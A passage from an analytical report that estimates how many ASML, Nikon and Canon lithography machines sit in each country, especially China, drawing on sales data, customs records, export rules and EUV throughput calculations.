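| United States | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 17.0 |
| Japan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| EMEA, with the Netherlands | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Singapore | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

A single year's sales are a poor guide to any of these countries. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, reports that ASML's revenue from Taiwan grew 134% in 2025. That figure appears to cover only system sales, because ASML's total sales there rose 92%. The number of lithography machines ASML sold worldwide fell 22% that year.

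Three steps turn the six-year totals into immersion machines.

The first step is to subtract service and upgrade revenue from each region's total sales. In 2025, Taiwan had 36% of this revenue, South Korea 25%, the United States 14%, EMEA 3%, and Japan and Singapore about 2% each, based on the difference between each region's total sales and its system sales. The next table shows the system sales that remain when service and upgrade revenue is divided among regions by these shares in all six years.

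Second, EUV sales have to be subtracted, and this step introduces most of the error. One method subtracts the EUV machines that each region probably received, using the counts by country from the previous section and an average price of €182 million. The other assumes that EUV made up the same share of system sales everywhere outside China except Singapore, about 60% over the six years. The two methods agree well for the United States and EMEA but badly for Taiwan, where a difference of ten EUV machines changes the remainder by €1.8 billion.

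Third, each €1 billion of ASML's non-EUV system revenue in those years included sales of about 10 immersion machines and 20 older ones. Applying that ratio everywhere ignores differences in what fabs buy. Memory makers and advanced foundries probably buy more immersion machines per euro spent, and European makers of power chips and sensors probably buy fewer.

| Region | System sales, 2020–2025 | Left after EUV | Immersion machines |
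|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | €28.4 billion | €2.6–11.4 billion | 25–115 |
| South Korea | €29.3 billion | €11.7–17.5 billion | 120–175 |
| United States | €12.1 billion | €4.8–5.9 billion | 50–60 |
| Japan | €4.4 billion | €1.8–3.3 billion | 20–35 |
| EMEA | €3.2 billion | €1.2–1.3 billion | about 12 |
| Singapore | €1.4 billion | €1.4 billion | about 14 |

Both methods give a total of about 320 immersion machines outside China, so only the split by location is in doubt. The low figure for Taiwan looks wrong, because TSMC built several advanced fabs in those years and most layers of an advanced chip still use DUV. The estimates below use the midpoints, less about 5% for used machines.

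In 2026 the growth has been outside China. Newsquawk's *ASML (ASML NA) CFO says low end of 2026 sales forecast range* reports that Dassen attributed the increase in DUV demand to other countries. The estimates add 65 immersion machines for the first nine months, nearly half of them in South Korea, in line with the country's share of system sales.

### From recent sales to the standing fleet

More than half of ASML's immersion machines date from before 2020. In 2020 Taiwan accounted for 34% of ASML's total sales, South Korea for 30%, the United States for 12%, Japan for 4% and EMEA for 3%. Those shares overstate how much of the earlier immersion sales went to Taiwan and South Korea, which were buying EUV machines in 2020, and understate how much went to regions that equipped their fabs earlier. The estimates therefore assume 25% each for Taiwan and South Korea, 17% for the United States, 8%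 each for Japan and EMEA and 5% for Singapore, with the remaining 12% mainly in China.

The trade press believes Intel bought most of Nikon's immersion machines. If so, they are mainly in the United States, with some in Ireland and Israel.

| Region | ASML, before 2020 | ASML, since 2020 | Nikon | Immersion fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 220 | 175 | 5 | 400 |
| United States | 150 | 60 | 105 | 315 |
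| Taiwan | 220 | 80 | 5 | 305 |
| Japan | 70 | 30 | 35 | 135 |
| EMEA | 70 | 10 | 30 | 110 |
| Singapore | 45 | 20 | 0 | 65 |

This leaves about 400 of the world's 1,730 immersion machines, nearly all of them in China. That figure comes from subtracting the other entries from the total, so any error in the table carries over into it.

For the older classes, the method is the same but the assumptions matter more. ASML's share of the fleet is smaller, and the estimates place 12% of its pre-2020 machines in EMEA instead of 8%, because European fabs mostly make simpler chips. They divide Nikon's and Canon's machines among regions using the split of Nikon's customers in the two years to March 2008, then reduce the resulting numbers by a fifth to allow for machines that the two companies have since sold to China or that earlier owners have resold there. The public accounts don't confirm the one-fifth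 reduction or the assumption that Canon's customers resemble Nikon's.

The ranges are too wide to check a government's declaration. Whether Taiwan reported 250 immersion machines or 380, this evidence could not show that any were missing.

### What customs records can add

Customs statistics could narrow the ranges because they record machines entering a country regardless of manufacturer, but none of the estimates here uses them. Their usefulness depends first on how finely a country classifies its imports.

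Nearly all countries classify traded goods under the Harmonized System, whose first six digits are the same everywhere. Code 8486.20 covers all machines for making semiconductor devices, including scanners and etching, deposition and ion-implant machines. Flat-panel equipment falls under 8486.30 and parts under 8486.90. Until 2007 the system had a separate code for "step and repeat aligners", so some old steppers are easier to trace than new scanners. Today customs data can be used to count lithography machines only where a country adds its own digits to distinguish them.

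Where such a code exists, the most informative figure is the unit value, the declared value divided by the number of machines. A single machine from the Netherlands at about €79 million is almost certainly an immersion machine, and one at €240 million is EUV. Averages over several machines are harder to interpret. Ten machines worth €800 million could be ten immersion machines, or three EUV, five KrF and two i-line machines, which together cost the same at 2025 prices. Monthly data by country of origin help because each entry covers fewer machines.

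Several things can distort the count:

- **Parts and partial shipments.** A large scanner travels in many crates. If an importer declares modules separately, one machine may appear as several cheap ones or disappear into the code for parts.
- **Used machines.** ASML's used systems sold for an average of €21 million in 2025, so a refurbished immersion machine could look like a new dry ArF one.
- **Re-exports.** A machine that passes through a trading hub, or returns to the Netherlands for refurbishment, can appear in the imports of a country where it does not stay. Subtracting exports corrects this only if both records use the same code.
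- **Domestic sales.** A Nikon scanner that goes from a factory in Japan to a Japanese fab never crosses a border. Import data would therefore miss most of the fleet in the country where Nikon and Canon are strongest.

Customs records show moves between fabs better than sales accounts do. When a chipmaker transfers its own machine to another country, customs should record it at the border, but ASML records no system sale and books any income from the relocation as service.

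### Regional patterns

South Korea and Taiwan have large fleets for different reasons. In South Korea, Samsung and SK hynix make memory in very large volumes, and DRAM needs only a few EUV exposures per wafer, so most of its layers depend on DUV. Taiwan's fleet is used for contract chipmaking, including at TSMC's older fabs and smaller firms such as UMC. Singapore has a smaller fleet, used by Micron for flash memory and by contract chipmakers for older processes. ASML's sales there doubled in 2025 to €608 million, which would include about six immersion machines if most of the money went on DUV systems.

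Japan has few immersion machines for the size of its industry but many machines of older types. Nikon and Canon made about 1,400 of its estimated 1,700 dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines, so an inspector who relied on ASML's service records would miss about four out of five of them. The upper end of Japan's range is high because Canon may have sold more of its machines at home than Nikon did.

In the United States and Europe, many fabs date from the 1990s and 2000s and make analog, power and automotive chips on 200 mm wafers. They keep their machines for decades and seldom buy new ones. ASML described demand for mainstream DUV outside China as weak in 2025. This is one reason its sales of older classes of machine fell that year, even though machines of those classes remained in use.

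India's fleet is very small. ASML's "Rest of Asia" line, which would include India, totaled about €21 million from 2020 to 2025, including service, which is less than the price of two new KrF machines. India's government runs a 180 nm line in Mohali, so the country has some older machines, perhaps one or two dozen. India is also trying to attract ASML, whose head of public affairs, Frank Heemskerk, described it as "rolling out the red carpet", according to *本土一台光刻机卖不出* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

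ASML's accounts do not list Russia separately. The country's largest chipmaker, Mikron, makes chips at 90 nm and above on wafers of 200 mm or smaller, which requires only older, non-immersion scanners. A fleet of several dozen is plausible, but this is a guess based on the size of the industry. Any scanners added after Western governments greatly expanded their sanctions in 2022 would have come mainly from resale, where manufacturers' accounts are least useful.

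### Europe's year without sales

In September 2026 Heemskerk said that ASML was selling nothing in Europe, because companies there were not investing or building new fabs. Shilov's *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026* (2026) and DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* apply the remark to the year so far, while WinFuture's *ASML schlägt Alarm* (2026) applies it only to the latest quarter.

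As 凤凰网 points out, the remark concerns new systems. A published share of 0% does not necessarily mean that ASML sold no machines, because it rounds regional shares to whole percentages. System sales in the first half of 2026 were about €12.8 billion, including the €6.28 billion reported in ASML's *Financial statements US GAAP Q1 2026* (2026). A share rounded to 0% could therefore represent up to €64 million, enough for five KrF machines or eleven i-line machines. Heemskerk's wording suggests that no machines were sold, but the percentage alone does not prove it.

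Even if sales were truly zero, they would be a poor guide to the number of machines already in Europe. In 2025, when EMEA made up 1% of system sales, ASML earned about €280 million there from service and upgrades, more than the roughly €245 million it earned from new systems. On the estimates above, ASML sold fewer than one in twenty of the region's DUV machines after 2019. If it sold none for another five years, and the fleet shrank by 1% a year, about 910 of the present 960 would remain.

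WinFuture overstates ASML's European service revenue, putting it at €2.76 billion for the second quarter of 2026, over five times ASML's total EMEA sales for all of 2025. The figure is probably ASML's worldwide service revenue for the quarter. Using it to estimate Europe's fleet would give several times too many machines.

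## How many lithography machines China has

China probably has about 2,500 DUV machines (including i-line), about a fifth of the world's total. About 410 of them are ArF immersion machines (plausible range 340 to 500), which matter most for AI chips because China has no commercial EUV machine. The immersion estimate relies mainly on sales data that ASML gave to a US congressional committee, so it is firmer than the estimates for most other countries. The counts of older machines are much rougher.

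| Class | Machines in China, September 2026 | Plausible range | World total | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArF immersion | 410 | 340–500 | 1,730 | 24% |
| Dry ArF | 180 | 120–250 | 875 | 21% |
| KrF | 1,000 | 700–1,500 | 4,300 | 23% |
| i-line | 900 | 500–1,900 | 4,900 | 18% |

The table covers every fab in mainland China, including those of Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC. It leaves out the few immersion machines that Chinese firms have built.

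### Unit sales from the toolmakers' own data

In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan committee that investigates competition with China, published data from five makers of chipmaking equipment, including ASML. The committee reported China's share of ASML's lithography sales by number of machines, a figure that ASML's annual reports do not give.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
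| China's share of immersion machines | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| China's share of dry machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| China's share of all lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |
| **Immersion machines sold to China** | **21** | **56** | **90** |
| **Dry machines sold to China** | **81** | **141** | **157** |

The first three rows are the committee's figures. The last two are the committee's percentages multiplied by ASML's worldwide unit sales, where "dry" includes dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines. Over the three years, China bought about 167 immersion machines and 379 dry ones.

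The committee's numbers hold up, although it wants tighter export controls and so has a reason to stress how much China buys. Its immersion and dry machines for 2024 add up to 247, which is 59% of the 418 lithography machines ASML sold that year and matches the committee's third row. The other two years also agree to within a percentage point. The numbers are also consistent with ASML's revenue. At 2025 prices, the machines sold to China in 2023 would have cost about €6.3 billion, and ASML's China sales that year were about €6.4 billion.

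China bought 59% of the machines ASML sold in 2024 but accounted for only 36% of its revenue, because it bought many cheap dry machines and no EUV machines. This difference explains why the committee's finding surprised people.

### The immersion count, period by period

Sales outside those three years have to come from other evidence.

| Period | Immersion machines to China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
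| Before 2020 | 100 | Assumed share of about 10% of ASML's earlier sales |
| 2020–2021 | 39 | China's 2022 share, applied to 149 machines |
| 2022–2024 | 167 | Select Committee data |
| 2025 | 85 | China's share of ASML's non-EUV revenue |
| January–September 2026 | 30 | China's share of revenue in the first half |
| Losses | −10 | |
| **Total** | **411** | |

In 2025, China bought about €8.1 billion of systems from ASML, which was 63% of ASML's revenue from non-EUV systems. Applying that share to 131 immersion machines gives an estimate of 82 for China. The true figure may be slightly higher, because Chinese buyers can no longer get the newest and most expensive immersion models.

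TrendForce, citing the Hong Kong China News Agency, reports that China imported 95 DUV systems in 2025. That figure can't cover all of ASML's DUV sales to China, because €8.1 billion divided by 95 is €85 million per machine. This is more than the average immersion machine costs, and China also bought many cheaper KrF and i-line machines. If the figure counts only immersion machines, it fits reasonably well and sets a sensible upper limit for the year.

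The number for 2026 could change most. Chinese customers bought about €2.1 billion of systems in the first half, enough for roughly 20 immersion machines and the usual older ones. ASML expects much stronger Chinese sales in the second half, so the nine-month total could reach 50.

Subtracting other countries' machines from the world total gave about 400 for China. Its agreement with the other estimate is encouraging, but the two methods are only partly independent because both use the same assumption about sales before 2020. That assumption is also the largest source of error, since China could have received between 60 and 150 machines in those years.

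### The figure of 1,400 machines

In November 2023, Shen Bo, the head of ASML in China, told the Chinese business outlet TMTPost that ASML would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines in the country by the end of that year (*ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China*, 2023). This is the best-known figure for China's fleet. *China's hoard of chip-making tools* (Addison, 2023) also quotes it, as an installed base of "close to 1,400".

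The total of 1,400 includes metrology machines. Lithography machines made up 72% of the machines ASML sold worldwide in 2024 and 61% in 2025. If the same shares apply to the total, about 850 to 1,000 of the machines are for lithography. The higher figure is more likely, because ASML has sold lithography machines in China since 1988 but metrology machines for a much shorter time.

Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) presumed that fewer than 600 of the 1,400 were lithography machines. That is hard to reconcile with the sales data, because China bought about 300 in 2022 and 2023, and Chinese customs recorded another 190 from the Netherlands in the three years before. A total below 600 would leave only about 100 machines from ASML's first three decades in the country.

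China has about 1,500 ASML lithography machines today, counting 1,000 at the end of 2023, 247 added for 2024, about 180 for 2025 and 90 for the first nine months of 2026. About 1,100 of these are older types (dry ArF, KrF or i-line). Subtracting other countries' machines from the world total leaves about 2,100 machines of these older types in China, so Nikon and Canon would have made the other 1,000. The class table divides ASML's older machines in the proportions it sold worldwide from 2022 to 2024, and the Japanese machines in the proportions of Nikon's and Canon's world fleets.

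Shen's phrase "will have installed" could cover every machine ASML has ever delivered to China, including any that fabs have since scrapped. Few ASML machines go out of use, so excluding scrapped ones would probably lower the count by only a few dozen.

### Two figures that mislead

The claim that China would have 600 DUV machines by 2025 is a translation error. Tom's Hardware took it from a DIGITIMES account of the same interview, then added ASML's correction that 600 was the number of DUV machines the company wanted to be able to build each year for the whole world. The original TMTPost interview quotes Shen as expecting a capacity of 500 to 600 a year by the end of 2025 or the start of 2026. The figure doesn't measure China's fleet, and it is well above ASML's actual sales of 279 DUV machines worldwide in 2025.

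AI Futures Project writes that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, which is far too low if it is meant to count all DUV machines. ASML sold China about 546 from 2022 to 2024, and customs recorded 347 Dutch lithography machines from 2021 to 2023.

The figure's origin is unclear, but it makes sense as a count of immersion machines. The committee's data show 167 for 2022 to 2024, and applying China's 2022 share to 2021 adds 21, for a total of 188. Most likely, someone shortened "immersion DUV" to "DUV". The figure could also come from the 176 Dutch machines that customs recorded in 2023 alone, though that would require a mistake about the dates as well.

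The difference matters for estimating what China could make. Treating 180 as all of China's recent DUV purchases would understate them by about two thirds. The figure also omits more than half of China's immersion fleet, including every machine bought before 2021 or after 2024.

### What Chinese customs recorded

Chinese customs data list lithography machines separately and give their country of origin. Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* reports the yearly totals for Dutch machines.

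| Year | Dutch lithography machines in Chinese customs data | ASML machines sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 40 | – |
| 2020 | 57 | – |
| 2021 | 93 | – |
| 2022 | 78 | 102 |
| 2023 | 176 | 197 |

Customs recorded 20 to 25 fewer machines than ASML sold in each of the two years that can be compared. Classification may explain the gap, since Hsiao mentions that China also imports "step and repeat aligners" from the Netherlands under a separate heading. The lag between shipment and recognised sale may also contribute. Customs totals also vary by source. CRI's *Research Report on China's Lithography Machine Import 2023-2032* counts 75 Dutch machines in 2021, 18 fewer than Hsiao.

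Customs totals that cover all countries of origin are much less useful. In 2023 China imported 794 machines in the customs category that is mostly lithography equipment, plus 296 step and repeat aligners. That is more than five times what ASML sold there. The average price in the main category was $8.9 million, and the Dutch machines raised that average.

CRI reports that China imported 283 lithography machines from Japan in 2021 for $352 million, or about $1.2 million each. A new ASML i-line machine costs several times as much, and Nikon sold only 27 chip machines worldwide in the year to March 2022, so most of the 283 were probably second-hand, or simpler equipment for packaging, LEDs and similar products. Including them in a count of chipmaking scanners would greatly overstate the total.

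The same split appeared in November 2023, when China imported 42 lithography machines for $816.8 million, according to the South China Morning Post. Sixteen were Dutch, making up 38% of the units and 93% of the value. They cost $762.7 million, an average of $48 million each, while the other 26 averaged $2 million.

Customs data also give the province where the importer is registered. In the first two months of 2024, China imported 32 Dutch machines worth $1.057 billion, according to TrendForce's *China Imports 32 Lithography Systems in 2 Months* (2024):

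| Province or city | Value | Share | Chipmakers there include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | $303 million | 28.7% | SMIC, Hua Hong |
| Beijing | $145 million | 13.8% | SMIC, a sister company of CXMT |
| Shandong | $131 million | 12.4% | SiEn |
| Sichuan | $131 million | 12.4% | – |
| Guangdong | $117 million | 11.1% | SMIC, SwaySure, PST, PXW |

Shandong's place on the list is informative because the province has few large fabs. SiEn, in the Shandong city of Qingdao, is one of several chipmakers that US lawmakers link to Huawei. But $131 million would buy only two immersion machines, or perhaps ten KrF machines, and a trading company could have imported them for a fab elsewhere.

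Two months of data are not enough to estimate how China's fleet is distributed among its provinces. Neither Anhui, where the memory maker CXMT is based, nor Hubei, where the flash-memory maker YMTC is based, appears in the top five, though both firms were buying equipment in those years. More recently, TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found that imports of chipmaking equipment of all kinds were concentrating in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing.

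### Which machines the rules allow

Export rules have shaped which models China has. Chinese fabs can't buy the newest immersion machines, but most can still buy an older one, the NXT:1980i.

| Machines | Position for buyers in China |
|---|---|
| EUV | The Dutch government has blocked all exports since 2019 |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i and newer immersion models | No licences for any Chinese buyer since January 2024 |
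| NXT:1970i and 1980i | Closed to a limited group of advanced fabs, open to others |
| Dry ArF, KrF and i-line | No country-wide ban |

In June 2023 the Netherlands announced an export licence requirement that took effect on 1 September. TechNode (2023) reported that ASML's existing licences let it keep shipping until the end of the year. Shortly before that deadline, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The revocation affected "a small number of customers in China", according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

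In October 2023 the United States restricted the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, but only for certain advanced fabs. The Netherlands took over licensing of those two models from the United States in September 2024 (van Gerven, 2024, *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*). This change did not close the rest of the Chinese market.

Chinese buyers responded to the rule by switching models. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that their orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. The NXT:1980i can make 7 nm-class chips with multipatterning, so the rule depends on who uses a machine and for what. A fab that buys one for 28 nm chips could later use it for more advanced ones or pass it to another company. This gap is the main criticism in AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

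The number of now-barred machines that reached China is uncertain, but a fair estimate is 10 to 25 from 2023, plus an unknown number from earlier years. If nearly all of the 90 immersion machines sold in 2024 were NXT:1980i, and sales followed the same pattern as orders, China bought just over 30 of that model in 2023. The other 25 or so immersion machines it bought that year would have been newer models. ASML's statements point to a lower number. TMTPost quotes Shen as saying that the products ASML could not ship in 2024 made up 10% to 15% of its 2023 business in China, equivalent to 8 to 12 immersion machines.

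The newer machines are more capable, but they may not let China make much more advanced chips. The committee wrote that the machines can work on 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm processes, but ASML told the committee that the share of working chips would probably be too low for production to make economic sense.

### Buying ahead of the rules

China's lithography imports surged before the licences ran out. Between July and November 2023 they were worth $3.7 billion, more than five times their value a year earlier, according to Tech Wire Asia (2024). China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 24% in the second quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

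Stockpiling only partly explains ASML's 2023 shipments to China. ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, told investors that Chinese customers had ordered most of their 2023 deliveries in 2022, Tom's Hardware reported. ASML had been filling less than half of Chinese demand because it could not build enough machines. When customers elsewhere postponed their deliveries, it could fill more of the Chinese orders. Lead times were around 18 months, so a machine that shipped in late 2023 had usually been ordered well before the Dutch announcement.

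That explanation fits 2024 less well. China received 90 immersion machines that year, after the first deadline had passed, and the tripling of NXT:1980i orders suggests buyers expected that model to be restricted next.

### The fall since 2024

China's share of ASML's sales has since dropped, but published percentages differ in what they count. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) gives 33% for 2025 and describes it as a share of total sales, but it is China's share of system sales. The 29.1% in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment* also counts service and upgrades, where China's share is smaller.

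| | Share of total sales | Share of system sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36% | – |
| 2025 | 29% | 33% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | – | 36% |
| First quarter of 2026 | – | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | – | 14% |
| 2026, ASML's July forecast | about 20% | – |

The quarterly figures for 2026 come from Kotasthane (2026), in *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal*, and from Tom's Hardware.

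China's share of ASML's sales is falling faster than its purchases, because demand for EUV is quickly increasing ASML's total sales. In July ASML forecast revenue of €43 billion to €45 billion for 2026. China's expected 20% share would be about €8.8 billion, compared with €9.5 billion in 2025 and €10.2 billion in 2024. ASML's finance chief expected growth in China to come mainly from domestic makers of logic chips, according to Eastmoney's *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%* (2026). China's share was well below 20% in the first half of the year, so the forecast depends on strong sales to China in the second half.

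The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban selling or servicing immersion machines anywhere in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2026, but as of about August neither chamber had scheduled a floor vote, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Which firms hold the immersion machines

No public source gives the number of lithography machines at any chipmaker in China. The breakdown below is estimated from spending figures and what each firm makes, and the ranges are wide.

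| Holder | Immersion machines | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 105 | 70–160 |
| CXMT | 80 | 45–120 |
| Huawei-linked fabs | 45 | 20–80 |
| YMTC | 30 | 15–55 |
| Hua Hong | 25 | 10–45 |
| Other Chinese firms | 35 | 15–70 |
| SK hynix | 45 | 25–65 |
| Samsung | 25 | 10–45 |
| TSMC | 10 | 5–20 |
| Other foreign firms | 10 | 5–20 |
| **Total** | **410** | |

SMIC planned capital spending of $7.5 billion in 2023, according to Addison. If it spent a fifth of that on lithography, it could have bought about 15 immersion machines that year, or 27% of China's purchases. At the same share of all China's purchases since 2020, SMIC would have bought about 87 machines, and it probably had around 20 before then.

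Huawei makes no chips under its own name, but it works closely with a group of newer fabs. The House Select Committee on the CCP names SwaySure, PST and PXW in Shenzhen, and SiEn in Qingdao. SwaySure, PST and SiEn were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, and PXW was a top customer of ASML and Tokyo Electron. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Huawei network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024. If a fifth of that went to lithography, it would buy about 15 immersion machines, a sixth of that year's purchases. If the network's share has been the same since the start of 2023, it has bought about 45.

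The foreign-owned fabs probably hold most of the machines that arrived before 2020. CXMT and YMTC were founded in 2016, so they could not have bought many before 2020. SK hynix was already making DRAM in Wuxi, and Samsung was making flash memory in Xi'an. TSMC's fab in Nanjing is smaller. In this estimate, foreign firms hold about 70 of the 100 early machines and about 20 that arrived later.

That leaves about 170 machines for CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong (China's second-largest contract chipmaker) and smaller Chinese firms. This estimate puts nearly half of them at CXMT because advanced DRAM has many fine layers, and without EUV CXMT has to print them all on immersion machines. YMTC and Hua Hong have smaller shares because YMTC's flash memory needs fewer fine patterns and Hua Hong mostly makes older kinds of chip. These shares are a judgment, and a current count from CXMT could easily change its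 figure by 30 machines.

At least half of the 90 machines sold to China in 2024 went to buyers that Washington had not yet listed. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment that year (€2.6 billion at the committee's exchange rate) to Chinese entities that were already on a US restricted list. Even if those entities had spent all of it on immersion machines, at the €60 million that Addison gives for a high-end DUV machine, they would have received about 43. The US government listed SwaySure, PST and SiEn that December.

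Lists of declared fabs have the same weakness. An agreement that tracked only the firms known to make advanced chips would have missed most of the immersion machines China bought in its busiest year. The committee also suspects that companies pass machines to each other after delivery.

### Stored, idle and upgraded machines

Some of China's machines are probably still in storage, but nobody has published a count. Addison wrote in 2023 that China had stockpiled more equipment than it needed for current or near-future production. He didn't say how many scanners were in storage, and his evidence was mostly about purchase volumes. SMIC gave a more ordinary reason for early deliveries, saying it had asked suppliers to speed up so that political delays would not hold up fabs it was already building.

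The best-documented idle machine was an ASML machine that belonged to HSMC, a start-up in Wuhan. HSMC used it to help win more than $2 billion from the provincial government, then pledged it as collateral for an $80 million loan. The company collapsed at the end of 2020 without producing a wafer.

The number of machines in storage could be significant. China bought about 230 immersion machines from 2023 to 2025. If it had stored one in ten, those 23 machines would use no wafers and little power, and would not appear in satellite images of working fabs. The installed total here would still include them.

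China has about a quarter of ASML's machines but accounted for about 18% of the company's service and upgrade revenue in 2025. This gap is weak evidence that some of the machines in China are idle, because it could also result from China's lack of EUV machines, which cost far more to maintain.

Machines in storage would also need ASML's help, or a good substitute, before they could print chips. Wennink has said that ASML can service most of its machines in China but cannot use export-controlled spare parts made in the US. Kotasthane argues that a full servicing ban would do more damage than a sales ban, because the machines China already has would deteriorate.

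Chinese fabs have been upgrading older immersion machines with better parts to improve their accuracy and speed, according to Tom's Hardware. Such upgrades can give China some of the advanced capacity that export controls have denied it.

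## Checking the counts against fab capacity

The world's advanced logic and memory fabs probably need about 340 EUV machines to process their wafers in 2026, close to the 360 or so counted from ASML's sales. The plausible range is 210 to 520, because chipmakers publish neither their output by process nor how fast their machines run in practice. The calculation starts from wafers instead of deliveries and divides the exposures that fabs need by the number one machine can make:

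**machines = (wafers per year × exposures per wafer) / (wafers per hour × hours per year × share of time running)**

Take a 3 nm fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, each with 20 EUV exposures. It needs 24 million exposures a year. If its machines run for 90% of the year's 8,760 hours, the number it needs depends on their speed:

| Wafers per hour | Exposures per machine per year | Machines needed |
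|---|---|---|
| 75 | 591,000 | 41 |
| 160 (rated speed of the NXE:3600D) | 1.26 million | 19 |
| 230 (rated speed of the NXE:3800E) | 1.81 million | 13 |

The answer varies by a factor of three, so a capacity estimate that relies on brochure speeds can be badly wrong.

### Rated and real throughput

According to *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), ASML's rated speeds are for a scanner with a clean light-collecting mirror exposing a test wafer with 96 full fields. The dose, or light energy reaching the resist, is 30 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²).

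The same ASML slides give the running total of wafers exposed on EUV machines, so we can work out real speeds. The total must count a wafer once for each pass, because fabs start far fewer than 52 million separate advanced wafers a year. The last column averages over every hour of the year, including downtime.

| Year | Exposures | Average number of machines shipped | Exposures per machine per calendar hour |
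|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 million | 40 | 17 |
| 2020 | 16 million | 69 | 26 |
| 2021 | 33 million | 106 | 36 |
| 2022 | 52 million | 154 | 39 |

Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, used ASML's data to reach a similar figure of 904 wafers per machine per day at the end of 2022.

These averages slightly understate the output of working machines, because they include some that had shipped but were not yet running. Installation and qualification take four to six months, according to Live in the Future's blog analysis *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* (2026). Leaving out each machine's first six months cuts the 2022 average to 126 machines and raises their output to 47 exposures an hour each. That is still only about 36% of their average rated speed, roughly 130 exposures an hour for the models in use.

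The best machines did much better. In June 2022 one NXE:3600D averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week, or 121 an hour, about three quarters of its rated speed. Over the whole year, 51 machines each made more than 500,000 exposures, or at least 57 an hour. A speed of 75 wafers an hour with 90% uptime comes to 68 per calendar hour, which is closer to the output of a busy production machine than to that of an average one.

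Dose is probably the largest reason for the shortfall. With too little light, random variation in the number of photons causes defects, so fabs often use more than 30 mJ/cm², which makes the machine scan more slowly. If exposure takes two thirds of the time spent on a wafer at the rated dose, doubling the dose cuts throughput to 60%.

The collector mirror also gets dirty. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) gives a performance loss of about 0.15% per billion light pulses for the NXE:3400B, an early production model. At 50,000 pulses a second, a month of continuous firing would reduce the mirror's performance by nearly a fifth. Replacing the mirror took a little over a day in 2019, down from as much as a week a few years earlier.

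EUV scanners had an average uptime of about 75% in 2019, according to AnandTech's *EUV wafers processed and TwinScan machine uptime*. Frequent updates to the machines accounted for about ten percentage points of the lost time. By 2022, average uptime had risen to just under 90%, and to about 93% for the NXE:3600D, SemiWiki reported after interviewing ASML's Mike Lercel. DUV scanners reach about 95%.

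But an available machine isn't always printing. It stops for mask changes, test wafers and recalibration, and sits idle when earlier steps fall behind. Demand also varies. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, put long-term fab utilisation at around 80%.

These losses multiply. Throughput starts at 160 wafers an hour and falls to 96 with the doubled dose, to 86 after allowing for 90% uptime, and to 69 at 80% utilisation. If changeovers and test wafers take another tenth, the result is 62 wafers per calendar hour, close to the figure for a busy machine. The dose and changeover losses are assumptions, and real fabs will differ.

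Chen considered a more surprising explanation, in which the machines stood idle about two thirds of the time and production wafers needed 57 EUV exposures on average. Fewer exposures would also fit the data. Chen's working figures of 250,000 wafers a month and 15 EUV layers, at one exposure per layer, give 3.75 million exposures a month. This is 87% of the 2022 average, and DRAM and research wafers could account for the rest. It is harder to tell whether the machines were idle or just running slowly, and Chen notes that very high doses could produce the same low output.

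### Exposures per wafer

The other uncertain input is the number of exposures, which depends on the process.

| Process | Exposures per wafer |
|---|---|
| 5 nm logic | 10–14 EUV |
| Samsung 4 nm logic | About 15 EUV |
| 3 nm logic | About 20 EUV |
| DRAM | About 5 EUV, possibly up to 10 later |
| 7 nm logic with EUV | 9 EUV |
| 7 nm logic without EUV | Up to 34 DUV in place of those 9 |

The logic figures come from SemiWiki and Live in the Future, and the 7 nm comparison from Tom's Hardware. Lercel told SemiWiki that DRAM has about eight critical layers, some of which could eventually need more than one exposure. The 1b and 1c DRAM generations, which fabs are now expanding, already use more EUV layers than earlier generations, according to Statementdog's transcript of ASML's July 2026 call.

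High NA machines reduce the number of scanners needed for a given capacity. Intel found that one High NA exposure can replace three standard ones (Malik, 2026, *The Future Of EUV*). A standard machine rated at 220 wafers an hour would need three exposures for such a layer, so it would finish about 73 wafers an hour. The latest High NA model reached 135 in acceptance tests, according to van Gerven, so it does the work of nearly two standard machines on those layers. The fleet has only about ten High NA machines, so their effect on world capacity is still small.

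### Does world output fit the EUV count?

Chipmakers do not publish wafer starts by process, so the wafer figures below are rounded working assumptions for 2026. The estimate adds 10% for research and test wafers.

| Wafers | Starts per month | EUV exposures per wafer | Exposures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
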